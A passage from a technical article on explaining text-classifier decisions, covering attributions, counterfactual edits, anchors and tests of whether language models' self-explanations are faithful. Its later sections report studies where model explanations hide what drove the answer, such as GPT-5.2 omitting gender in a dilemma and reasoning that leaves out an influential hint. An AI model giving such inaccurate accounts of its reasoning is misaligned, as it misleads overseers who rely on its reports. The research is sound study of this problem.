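The original weights helped most, so they evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task. On a fourth dataset, medical notes on anemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals. A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different weights.

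But words that are useful for the task are not necessarily the ones that a particular prediction depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, run no new experiment but ask what people want attention weights for. Usually a developer wants to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction. Attribution methods are designed to show this, so Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to use attention instead.

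For debugging a classifier, the exchange seems to leave attention with some value as a clue to what a model has learned, but not as evidence of why an email went into a category. Attention weights have no sign and don't depend on which score is being explained, so the same weights would have to explain both the "billing" logit and the "complaint" logit. A modern transformer also has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, so someone must decide how to combine them. Attention rollout, which links the weights of successive layers, scored −0.64 in the film review test by Achtibat and colleagues, worse than random.

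### Access, cost and large language models

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how much computation they take.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for one text | Signed scores | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Embeddings and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | No | Neural networks |
| Gradient times input | Embeddings and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | Neural networks |
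| Integrated gradients | Embeddings, gradients and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Yes | Neural networks, less reliable if parts switch on and off |
| AttnLRP | All layers, with a rule for each operation | One or two forward passes and one backward pass | Yes | Transformers with suitable rules |
| Attention weights | Attention layers | One forward pass | No | Models with attention |
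| Leave-one-out | Output only | One run per word, plus one | Yes | Any classifier |

None of the gradient methods would work on the newsgroups forest, because a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined. All of them are fast enough to use on a fine-tuned BERT. Poché and colleagues say an attribution typically requires 5 to 20 gradient computations or 10 to 100 forward passes, which take seconds. Twenty interpolation points may be too few for integrated gradients, so it is worth checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the document and on the baseline.

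LRP takes more work to set up, since a new kind of layer may need a new rule. Achtibat and colleagues' LXT library covers LLaMA and other models. To avoid rewriting each model, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the record of operations that training software already keeps for computing gradients.

Results on large models that generate text are less clear. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared nine sets of scores, including one random set, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification datasets and two datasets with longer answers. When they mostly kept the high-scoring tokens in Llama's input, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all averaged about 0.50, where higher is better, compared with 0.49 for attention and 0.43 for random scores.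 When they mostly removed the high-scoring tokens from Mistral's input, the three gradient methods and the random scores all got between 0.49 and 0.50.

Integrated gradients may have been at a disadvantage, because Huang and Chan approximated them with only 16 points to save memory. They didn't include AttnLRP, so the evidence for its lead on LLaMa 2 comes from its developers' own tests. For now, a developer working with a large open model should probably run two methods and, when they disagree about a word, check it by removing it from the document.

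Mixture-of-experts models cause a further problem for integrated gradients. For each token, these models use only a few of their many blocks, called experts. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the real text, the choice of experts can change, making the output jump by an amount that the gradients don't include. In Nguyen's tests on one such model, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding points didn't reliably help. When Nguyen used the experts chosen for the real text at every point, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200.

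The ranking of the tokens was more reliable than the totals. Even with the switching, removing tokens in order of their scores beat random orders for 91% of the outputs tested. Scores from such a model may therefore be good enough to pick out the most important words in an email, but they are not exact shares of the logit.

A vendor's interface that returns only text makes it impossible to compute gradient lengths, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP or attention weights. This is still true if the interface also returns label probabilities, but leave-one-out then takes fewer calls because there is no need to estimate those probabilities by counting repeated replies. Shilpika and colleagues' method needs no gradients, but it needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which are easy to get only when the model runs locally.

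A developer could compute gradients on an open model that usually gives the same labels as the vendor's. But the scores would explain the open model, and two models can label the same email "phishing" because of different words.

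## Finding the smallest edit that changes the category

The recipient of a misfiled email may only want to know what would have had to be different for it to reach the inbox, rather than how much each word contributed. A counterfactual is an edited version of the document that the classifier puts in a different category, so it answers this question directly. The smaller the edit, the easier it is to see what made the difference.

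### Minimal sets of words to remove

The simplest edit is to delete words. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words that meets three conditions:

1. All the words occur in the document.
2. Removing all of them changes the category.
3. Removing only some of them does not.

Removing a word means removing every occurrence of it. The third condition makes the set minimal, but not necessarily the smallest possible, since a different set with fewer words may also change the category.

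Trying every combination takes too long for all but the shortest texts, so Martens and Provost build up the sets step by step:

1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. Record any word whose removal changes the category.
2. From the sets that haven't changed the category, pick the one whose removal lowered the score most.
3. Add each remaining word to that set in turn and run the classifier again, skipping any combination that contains a set already recorded.
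4. Record the sets that change the category and return to step 2, for up to 30 rounds by default.

Suppose the threshold for phishing is 0.5 and the email is "Please verify your password by Friday". Deleting any one word leaves the score at 0.80 or higher. The search then deletes "verify" together with each of the other five words in turn. Deleting "verify" and "password" lowers the score to 0.10, so the classifier labels the email safe. The search finds this pair after running the classifier on 11 edited copies.

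This would not have been clear from the leave-one-out scores of 0.10 per word, which suggest that the email would still go to junk without either word.

The smallest edit depends on the threshold, which isn't used to compute word scores. At a threshold of 0.85, removing either word would be enough. At 0.05, no deletion would work, because the score never falls below 0.10.

For a linear classifier with two categories, the first set the search finds is the smallest possible. The search removes the words with the largest contributions first, so if the top four don't bring the score below the threshold, no other four words can.

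This guarantee doesn't hold for other classifiers, and redundant words can mislead the search. In the earlier example where "password", "passcode" or "PIN" alone is enough for a score of 0.90, removing one or two of them doesn't change the score, so the scores don't show which words to remove together. In a long email, the search might not find all three within 30 rounds. Martens and Provost tried a second search that replaced several words in a set with fewer. It shortened less than 1% of the sets, by one word each, and took up to two hours per set. But they tested only support vector machines that used word counts, and a transformer may behave differently.

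### Results on web pages and newsgroup posts

Martens and Provost's main test used 25,706 web pages from a firm that keeps advertisements off objectionable sites. Half contained adult content. They explained the classifier's decisions on 100 test pages it had labelled as adult. In a second test, they sorted the 20 Newsgroups posts into seven broad categories, with a separate classifier for each.

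| Data and classifier | Most words allowed | Documents explained | Average size of smallest set | Average time to first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, linear | 30 | 84% | 15.1 words | 3 seconds |
| Web pages, nonlinear | 30 | 82% | 11.1 words | 169 seconds |
| Newsgroups, linear | 10 | 89–98% | 1.8–3.1 words | 0.02–0.08 seconds |
| Newsgroups, nonlinear | 10 | 82–97% | 1.8–3.3 words | 0.14–1.30 seconds |

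The nonlinear classifier for web pages took longer mainly because each run was slower. These times were measured on a desktop computer more than ten years ago, so the number of runs is a better guide to how much computation the search needs today. Finding a 15-word set in an email with 300 different words takes about 4,400 runs if the search never has to backtrack. A prompted model that gives ten replies per copy of the email would need to generate 44,000 replies.

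For pages that the linear classifier wrongly labelled as adult, the smallest set of words whose removal changed the label averaged 9.2 words, compared with 15.3 for correctly labelled ones. This would be expected if the wrongly labelled pages were closer to the threshold. One of them became non-adult when "searches" and "airline" were removed, so a developer could start by examining those two words. For some other pages counted as errors, the set was full of sexual terms, so the human label was probably wrong.

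The sets also varied a lot from page to page. Martens and Provost needed a list of more than 2,000 of the highest-weighted words to explain even half of the pages.

### Why an email was not classed as phishing

The search sometimes finds no set, or finds a set that makes no sense. For each case, Martens and Provost propose a "hyper-explanation" of why the ordinary explanation is missing or odd.

The hardest cases involve the default category, which a document gets when nothing in it points to another category. For a phishing filter, this is "safe". Suppose someone asks why the email "Lunch on Friday?" was not classed as phishing. Its phishing score is 0.10, and no deletion raises it. The only true answer is that the email contains none of the many combinations of words that would have made it phishing. Adding either "verify" or "password" would raise the score to 0.80. A real classifier might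 respond to thousands of other additions, and there is no good reason to single out one of them.

The question is more useful when the email really was phishing and the filter missed it. There are then two main possibilities:

- **The classifier found no sign of phishing.** The email may be in a language that was missing from the training data. Removing words won't help, and the developer needs to add vocabulary or training examples.
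- **Other words outweighed the signs of phishing.** A scam might include a copy of a bank's legal footer, for example. Removing the footer could then change the category to phishing, and the search can find those words.

For all 46 adult pages that their classifier had missed, Martens and Provost found a set of words whose removal changed the classification to adult. For one page, the words were "watch" and "bikini". They suggest that the training data may have had too few adult pages that also mentioned bikinis. On a harmless page, the same search would probably list every word except the few suspicious ones.

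A document can also contain so much evidence for its category that no small set of deletions would change it. One page needed about 40 deletions because many words each added a little to the score. Other pages contain many strong signs of the category. In both cases, the software can show the best partial set and how far it lowered the score.

When a set looks strange, the last kind of hyper-explanation provides a similar training document with the same category. One wrongly labelled page had a set including "investments", "index" and "fund". The most similar page shared 44 of its 57 words, was also in the adult category, and appeared to be a list of links on various topics. A developer could check whether that page had the wrong label or contained adult images that the text classifier couldn't process.

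### Replacing words

Replacing words instead of deleting them avoids broken sentences. "Please review your timesheet by Friday" changes the same two words and also scores 0.10 on the invented classifier, but it reads like a real email.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, generate such replacements in two stages. First, they train the language model T5 to fill gaps in documents so that the text fits a given category, placing the gaps where the classifier's gradients are largest. Second, they blank out part of the document to be explained, give T5 the desired category, and generate 15 versions. They use a binary search to adjust how much text to blank out, up to 55%, and carry the best three versions into the next round. They stop when the classifier's category changes.

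The edits changed the category of all 5,000 film reviews and 99.2% of the newsgroup posts. On average, they altered 17% of the words in a review and 26% of the words in a post. Choosing the gaps at random raised the average for reviews to 26%. The method took about 15 seconds per review. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit.

Changing only "7/10" to "4/10" in one enthusiastic review switched the classifier's label from positive to negative. A human reader would still call the review positive, so the classifier is probably using the numerical rating as a shortcut. Ross and colleagues then checked for this shortcut across many reviews. But the edit both removes a sign of a positive review and adds a sign of a negative one. To separate the two effects, a developer can just delete "7/10" and see whether the label still changes.

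Polyjuice, another generator, works separately from the classifier. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), it is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on existing pairs of original and edited texts. It generates many variants, and the user keeps those that change the prediction most. Users can request a type of edit, such as a negation or a deletion, but not a target category, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that the training pairs don't exist for every classification task.

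Newer tools use large language models without training them for each task. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model proposes an edit, and the classifier then labels the edited document. If the category hasn't changed, the model gets feedback and tries again, stopping at the first edit that changes the category. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of high-scoring words, or the language model's own written criticism.

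### What makes an edit good

A good edit changes the category, is small, and reads naturally, but these aims conflict. Replacing the whole phishing email with "Happy birthday!" would change the category and read naturally, but would not explain the original classification. Deleting two words is a smaller change but leaves a broken sentence.

The table shows the conflict in Wang and colleagues' results for news articles that Llama 3.3 70B edited to change the category chosen by a BERT classifier. FIZLE only asks Llama for a minimal edit, CGG points it to important words, and Causal What-Ifs has it revise its edits without outside feedback. Similarity is 1 when a language model represents the original and edited texts identically. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to GPT-2, a rough measure of how natural it is.

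| Method | Category changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 41.6% | 0.71 | 57 |
| CGG | 52.6% | 0.69 | 122 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 63.6% | 0.46 | 44 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 90.0% | 0.53 | 64 |
| iFlip, all feedback | 97.5% | 0.46 | 66 |

No method is best on all three measures. FIZLE's edits stayed closest to the original but failed more than half the time, while the most successful version of iFlip made some of the largest changes. This conflict between success and small edits nearly disappeared on film reviews, where iFlip using written criticism changed the category of 99.6% of the reviews and kept the similarity at 0.90. A similar conflict appears when models propose edits to change their own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), asking for minimal edits cut the success rate on one dataset from 97% to 36%.

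The word scores used as feedback didn't need to be very good. With a smaller language model, pointing to the words with the highest SHAP scores changed the category of 80.2% of the news articles, compared with 79.4% for random words. A poor attribution can still lead to a valid counterfactual, because running the classifier on the edited article shows whether the category has changed.

People seem to like iFlip's edits, although the evidence is thin. Three participants rated edits to ten news articles on a six-point scale for how well each one showed what to change to get a different outcome. iFlip averaged 5.1, FIZLE 2.9 and CGG 2.7.

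### Words that are enough to keep the category

A sufficient set is a set of words that keeps the category the same however the rest of the text changes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) calls such a set an anchor if the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of altered copies of the text that keep those words. In the review "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" form the anchor for "positive".

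Their search starts with no words, adds the word that makes the prediction most stable, and repeats this until the set passes the 95% test. When two candidates are too close to rank, it runs the classifier on more copies. If several anchors pass, the method picks the one that applies to the most copies. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) explains that, for text, this is the shortest anchor. The same paper describes the usual way of making the copies, which is to replace each word outside the anchor with "UNK" with a 50% chance.

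The classifier labels the invented email as phishing unless "verify" and "password" are both missing. With no words held in place, both are missing from a quarter of the copies, so the prediction stays the same in only 75% of them. Keeping either word raises this to 100%. Each word is therefore an anchor by itself, although removing either one alone doesn't change the category. If the classifier needed both words to detect phishing, removing either one would change the category, but neither would be an anchor by itself.

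| What the classifier needs for "phishing" | Smallest set to remove | Smallest anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Either "verify" or "password" | Both words | Either word |
| Both "verify" and "password" | Either word | Both words |

An analyst who sees both kinds of set can tell these two classifiers apart. A single score per word often can't do this.

In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour on new examples more accurately and with less effort than linear explanations did. However, an anchor is tested only on altered copies of one document, so a classifier might treat a genuine notice containing "verify" differently.

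Anchors can also be uninformative when the evidence is overwhelming. Suppose an email contains five words, any one of which is enough for "phishing". Random replacement removes all five in only 3% of the copies, so the prediction stays the same in 97% of them even when no word is held fixed. *A Sea of Words* (2022) requires an anchor to contain at least one word, so an irrelevant word such as "Friday" would qualify.

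Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, observed that Anchors did poorly on documents classified with high confidence. Their method, FRED, goes back to removing words but doesn't require the category to change. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average score by a chosen percentage, 15% by default. It estimates the drop from about 3,000 copies of the document in which each word has a 50% chance of being altered.

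For the invented email, the average score over all copies is 0.65. In copies without "verify" it is 0.45, a drop of 31%, so FRED's default setting would return just one of the two words. The user would have to raise the required drop to 50% to get both. Either result is correct, but a recipient could easily misread the first as meaning that deleting that word alone would have changed the email's category.

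FRED can replace words with ones of the opposite sentiment, such as "great" with "awful". This lowers the classifier's confidence more than removing the words does, but the score then includes the effect of adding "awful" as well as that of losing "great". In tests with a RoBERTa classifier on restaurant reviews, removing the words FRED chose lowered confidence by 0.55, compared with 0.53 for LIME's and 0.54 for Anchors'. These differences are too small to favour one method.

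### Several right answers and who should see them

A document often has more than one minimal set. Suppose a linear phishing classifier adds 1.0 for each of "verify", "password" and "account", has a bias of −1.5, and predicts phishing when the total is above 0. An email with all three words scores 1.5. Removing one word leaves 0.5, and removing any two leaves −0.5. Each of the three pairs is therefore a minimal set, and each leaves out a word that matters just as much as the two it includes.

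Martens and Provost found about 12 smallest sets of words per web page with the linear classifier. For one page, three sets shared six words and differed only in the seventh, which only pushed the score past the threshold. Sometimes the sets share no words. For example, a post about organ donation was put in the category that includes atheism, and removing either "atheist" or both "god" and "believe" was enough to change the category. Software and people also choose different edits. On 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues' software changed only about 30% of the words that human editors had changed.

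An analyst should see several sets of words, with the threshold and the score after each edit. Words that appear in every set are the best candidates for further tests. If the sets barely overlap, the prediction has several independent causes, and fixing one may not change it.

A recipient usually needs only one set, worded so that the logic is clear. For the invented email, the notice could read: "This email would have reached your inbox without the words 'verify' and 'password'. Removing only one of them would not have been enough." If other sets of the same size exist, the notice should mention that other changes would also have worked. Otherwise the recipient may think these were the only words that mattered.

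Showing the edit to senders could help a bank reword genuine notices that keep going to junk, but it could also help a criminal get past the filter. Ross and colleagues warn about the same risk with hate speech edited to fool a toxicity classifier. A company that runs a phishing filter may therefore prefer to show exact edits only to its own analysts and to recipients, and to review the email when a sender complains.

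## Asking a language model to explain its own classification

A prompted classifier can write an explanation as easily as a label. Asking for one adds a sentence to the prompt, requires no gradients or probabilities, and gives the recipient of a misfiled email an explanation they can read. A fine-tuned BERT can't do this because it outputs only logits. Another language model could comment on BERT's label, but its explanation would be a guess made without access to BERT's internal computation.

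Self-explanations come in four common forms, and each allows a different check. The replies below are invented.

| Form | Possible reply about "Please verify your password by Friday" | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted words | "verify", "password" | Remove the words and classify the email again |
| Free-text reasons | "It asks for login details, which is typical of phishing" | Use the reason to predict the labels of similar emails |
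| Reasoning before the label | "There is a deadline and a request for a password, so this is phishing" | Change something in the email and see whether the reasoning mentions it when the label changes |
| Proposed edit | "Please review your timesheet by Friday" | Classify the edited email |

None of these explanations is guaranteed to describe how the model reached the label. The model computes the label from thousands of numbers per token and keeps no record of those calculations in words. When someone later asks for a reason, the model runs again on the text with the label and question added, and generates a likely continuation. It was trained on many phishing warnings written by people, which often mention passwords and deadlines, and it can write a sensible explanation from those alone, whatever the label depended on.

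The explanation may still be accurate, since the same network processes the same email when it classifies and when it explains. Reasoning written before the label has the further advantage that it can affect the label, because the model reads it first. But the email may have already determined the label before the model wrote any reasoning.

### Quoted words and instruction words

Quotations are the easiest explanations to compare with an attribution, since both pick out words from the document. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters for quotations and for edited texts on three classification tasks. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but the reasoning they suggested differed from the models' actual reasoning. Agreement with people is poor evidence of faithfulness, because *ICE*, a framework for evaluating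 explanations against random baselines, found practically no correlation between the two.

Comparing quotations with an attribution also raises a problem that doesn't arise with BERT. A prompted classifier reads its instructions along with the email, so an attribution method can give much of the score to instruction words such as "classify" or "phishing". The output does depend on the instructions, since without them the model might reply to the email instead of labelling it. But a request for quotations from the email excludes the instructions.

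Suppose the instructions receive 70% of the attribution, "verify" and "password" 12% each, and the email's other four words 6% in total. When the scores are rescaled to cover only the email, "verify" and "password" together have 80%, so an explanation that quotes those two words matches the attribution. If the whole email had received only 1%, the same rescaling could make noise look like a clear ranking. An analyst should therefore report the email's share of the total before rescaling and, as Nguyen's Attribution Contract requires, state which words could receive a score.

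High scores on the instructions can help with debugging. If the prompt lists "an urgent tone" as a sign of phishing and that phrase gets a high score, the developer can delete it from the prompt and see which emails change category. The model is unlikely to mention the phrase if the developer asks only for words from the email.

### Free-text reasons

A free-text reason may not contain any words from the document, which makes it hard to test by deletion. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the concepts in a question that the explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. Some explanations hid the influence of bias on a social bias task, and some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers to medical questions.

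Researchers can also compare the words in an explanation with words known to be useful for the task. Patil did this with labels and explanations from DeepSeek-R1, using a linear classifier to find the five words in each text that most supported the label and the five that most opposed it. For news articles that DeepSeek-R1 classified correctly, its explanations included 53% of the supporting words and 15% of the opposing ones. For articles it misclassified, the figures were 47% and 25%. So an explanation that cites a lot of evidence for another category may be a reason to check the label. This comparison doesn't show what DeepSeek-R1 relied on, though, because the word weights came from the linear classifier.

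Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test a reason by adding its opposite to the prompt. If f is the model's score for its original answer, the explanation gets:

f(question) − f(question with the opposite of the explanation added)

In an example from the 2024 version of *FaithLM*, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and explains that similar poles push each other away. When the researchers add a statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the model changes its answer to "yes".

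For the phishing email, the added sentence might be "Requests to verify a password are typical of legitimate email." If the phishing score falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the explanation scores 0.70. However, the added sentence is a new instruction, and a model might follow it even if the password request hadn't affected its original classification. An analyst could check for this by also adding the opposite of a reason the model didn't give, such as "Deadlines are typical of legitimate email." If that lowers the phishing score just as much, the 0.70 is weak evidence that the original reason affected the classification.

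FaithLM also uses the score to improve explanations. A language model is given the earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new one, repeating this until the answer flips or it reaches the attempt limit. Chuang and colleagues report higher faithfulness scores on three datasets and better agreement with human explanations. However, this process selects the explanation with the most persuasive opposite, so the chosen explanation needs a check that wasn't used to select it.

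### Reasoning written before the label

The best-known test of written reasoning adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. If the answer changes to X and the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. For an email classifier, the hint could be a subject line that another filter has marked "[SUSPECTED SPAM]".

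*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test stops working as models improve, because the hints no longer mislead better models. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason. A model that ignores the professor's hint passes, but that doesn't show whether its reasoning is accurate about anything else.

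Researchers also disagree about what failing the test means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right if faithful means that the stated reasons are true, since an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For debugging, though, an omission may be just as harmful as a false reason. If the "[SUSPECTED SPAM]" mark changes the label, the developer needs to know that, even if everything in the model's explanation about passwords is accurate.

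### Edits that should change the label

A proposed edit is easier to test than a stated reason, because the model either gives the edited text a different label or doesn't. The test has to run in a new session, so that the context doesn't include the earlier label or the request for an edit.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* also tests whether the edits are as small as possible. Ordinary text usually has too many possible edits to check, so the study uses short descriptions made from small tables. In one task, a model predicts whether a house's price is above $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked each of seven models about all 1,600 combinations of these values, so for any given house they could find the closest one that the model labeled differently.

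When asked for any edit that would change the label, the models usually succeeded but changed far more than necessary. On average across the models and three datasets, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to bring a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct but doesn't show which feature mattered or how much it had to change.

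When asked for the smallest edit, the models instead changed too little, and most edits left the label unchanged. o3's success rate dropped to around 40%, although its successful edits were now very close to the smallest possible. The average share of edits that were exactly the smallest possible rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Random variation in the labels explained little of the problem, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. The distance measure wasn't too difficult for the best models either. When o3 had to pick the closest of four houses, it was right every time.

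A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict what label it would give the edited house. It often wrote about the task as if another model would do the labelling. Telling it to predict its own labels raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

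Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results with ordinary text. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit texts so that the models' own labels would change. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences labelled by how one relates to the other. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence.

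The two studies disagree about whether more capable models do better, since the table study found no clear relationship. This may be partly because a film review's label is easier to change, often by replacing "great" with "awful". Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar each edited text was to the original, but they couldn't know whether a smaller edit would have worked, so models could have had a high success rate on reviews while changing more than necessary.

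Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model name the key evidence first and then edit it. This made the edits smaller and closer to the passages people had marked, but less likely to change the label. Someone reading the edits without testing them would probably have preferred this method, even though it succeeded less often. Keeping the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 settings.

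### Whether explanations help predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which shares two authors with the table study, Harry Mayne and Adam Mahdi, reaches a more favourable conclusion. The paper's premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose a classifier labels the invented email as phishing and explains that the email asks for a password. An observer would then guess that the classifier will label "Please review your timesheet by Friday" as safe. If the classifier had cited the deadline instead, the observer would have guessed phishing and been wrong.

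Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in one or two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. They saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and predicted its answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is:

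(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. The comparison with the no-explanation case matters because observers can often guess correctly from the first answer alone.

Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Using the models' reasoning in place of the explanations they gave to users led to the same conclusions.

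Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained, without mentioning gender, that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved and killed the men. Among the models listed in the study, the share of explanations for which all five observers predicted wrongly ranged from 6% to 15%, and it was highest for the smallest models.

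Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as using GPT-5's explanation in place of Claude 4.5's.

| Models tested | Gain with their own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
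| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the advantage is small, since another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what a capable model would consider a good reason for the answer. This knowledge would be least useful when a classifier relies on a strange shortcut, such as a header line.

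The favourable result and the failures in the table study are compatible because the tasks differ. Suppose a model labels a house as expensive whenever it has more than 3,400 square feet. If it gives size as its reason for labelling a 5,000-square-foot house as expensive, an observer can predict the label of a 1,500-square-foot house. Finding the smallest edit that changes the label also requires the exact threshold, which the explanation doesn't include even though it is true. The observers also had only two answers to choose from, and even the best explanations removed only about a third of their errors.

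The studies also used different generations of models, so some of the difference in results may come from improvements in the models. Neither study used real emails, and the main tests in both describe each case with a short list of features. An email contains many more things that could affect a label, so the model has more opportunity to leave out the important one.

### CC-SHAP and what consistency means

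CC-SHAP compares the words that influenced a label with the words that influenced the explanation. It first estimates Shapley values for the label by masking words in the email and measuring the change in the label's probability. It does the same for the explanation, then scales each set of values so that the absolute values add up to 1. If pᵢ and eᵢ are the scaled values of word i for the label and the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

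sum of pᵢeᵢ / (√(sum of pᵢ²) × √(sum of eᵢ²))

The score is 1 when the two sets have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the invented email, "verify" and "password" each have half of the influence on the label. If each also has half of the influence on the explanation, the score is 1. If "Friday" has 0.8 of the influence on the explanation and "verify" and "password" have 0.1 each, the score is 0.17.

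Kuikel applied the method to 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Correct on phishing | Correct on legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

The two Llama models were highly consistent but missed most of the phishing emails. Wizard caught 16 of the 20, but its consistency was very low. A model can be consistent and wrong if it bases both its label and its explanation on the same irrelevant words. Three models are too few to show that more consistent models are generally less accurate. With only 20 phishing emails, a measured accuracy of 40% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 19% and 64%.

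For example, Llama 2 called a fake Chase Bank survey legitimate, partly because the sender's name matched the bank's, and scored 0.99. The other two models correctly called it phishing, and both mentioned the sender's address and the urgent tone, but Llama 3 scored 0.90 and Wizard 0.29. An analyst reading the two correct explanations would have no reason to expect such different scores.

The scores can differ this much because CC-SHAP only measures which words in the email made the explanation's text more or less likely, not what the explanation means. A model might write "This is phishing because of the deadline" only when it sees "verify" or "password". Those words would then influence both the label and the explanation, and the score would be high even though the stated reason is false. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false either. An explanation contains many words besides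 the reason itself, and the email can affect the explanation's wording in ways unrelated to the label.

A very high score could also come from the masking. If removing certain words makes the email hard to understand, almost any reply may become less likely, and the label and explanation would appear to depend on the same words. Kuikel's study has no control for this, such as comparing the label with an unrelated output like a one-line summary of the email. If the summary also scored 0.95, the high scores for explanations would mean little.

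*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) notes that Parcalabescu and Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, think tests presented as measuring faithfulness measure only consistency. That description fits CC-SHAP too. A low CC-SHAP score is a reason to investigate an explanation, but a high score is not enough reason to trust it.

Developers can also train a model to make its explanations more consistent with its decisions. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) improved this consistency, and the improvement carried over to other domains. But training could make an explanation match a label more closely without making the stated reason true. It could also change how the model classifies, so the new explanations might not apply to the original classifier.

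### A test that uses only the classifier's replies

Anyone who can send emails to a prompted classifier can test its quotations as follows:

1. Classify the email, and record the label and its probability if the interface provides one.
2. Ask the model to quote a fixed number of words that mattered most, such as two or five. Without a limit, it could quote half the email. Reject any word that does not appear in the email.
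3. Remove every occurrence of the quoted words. Leave the instructions and the rest of the email unchanged.
4. Classify the shortened email in a new session that contains neither the original label nor the quotations.
5. Make several other copies of the original email, removing the same number of randomly chosen words from each, and classify each copy in its own new session.
6. Compare how often the label changes, or how far its probability falls, in the two cases.

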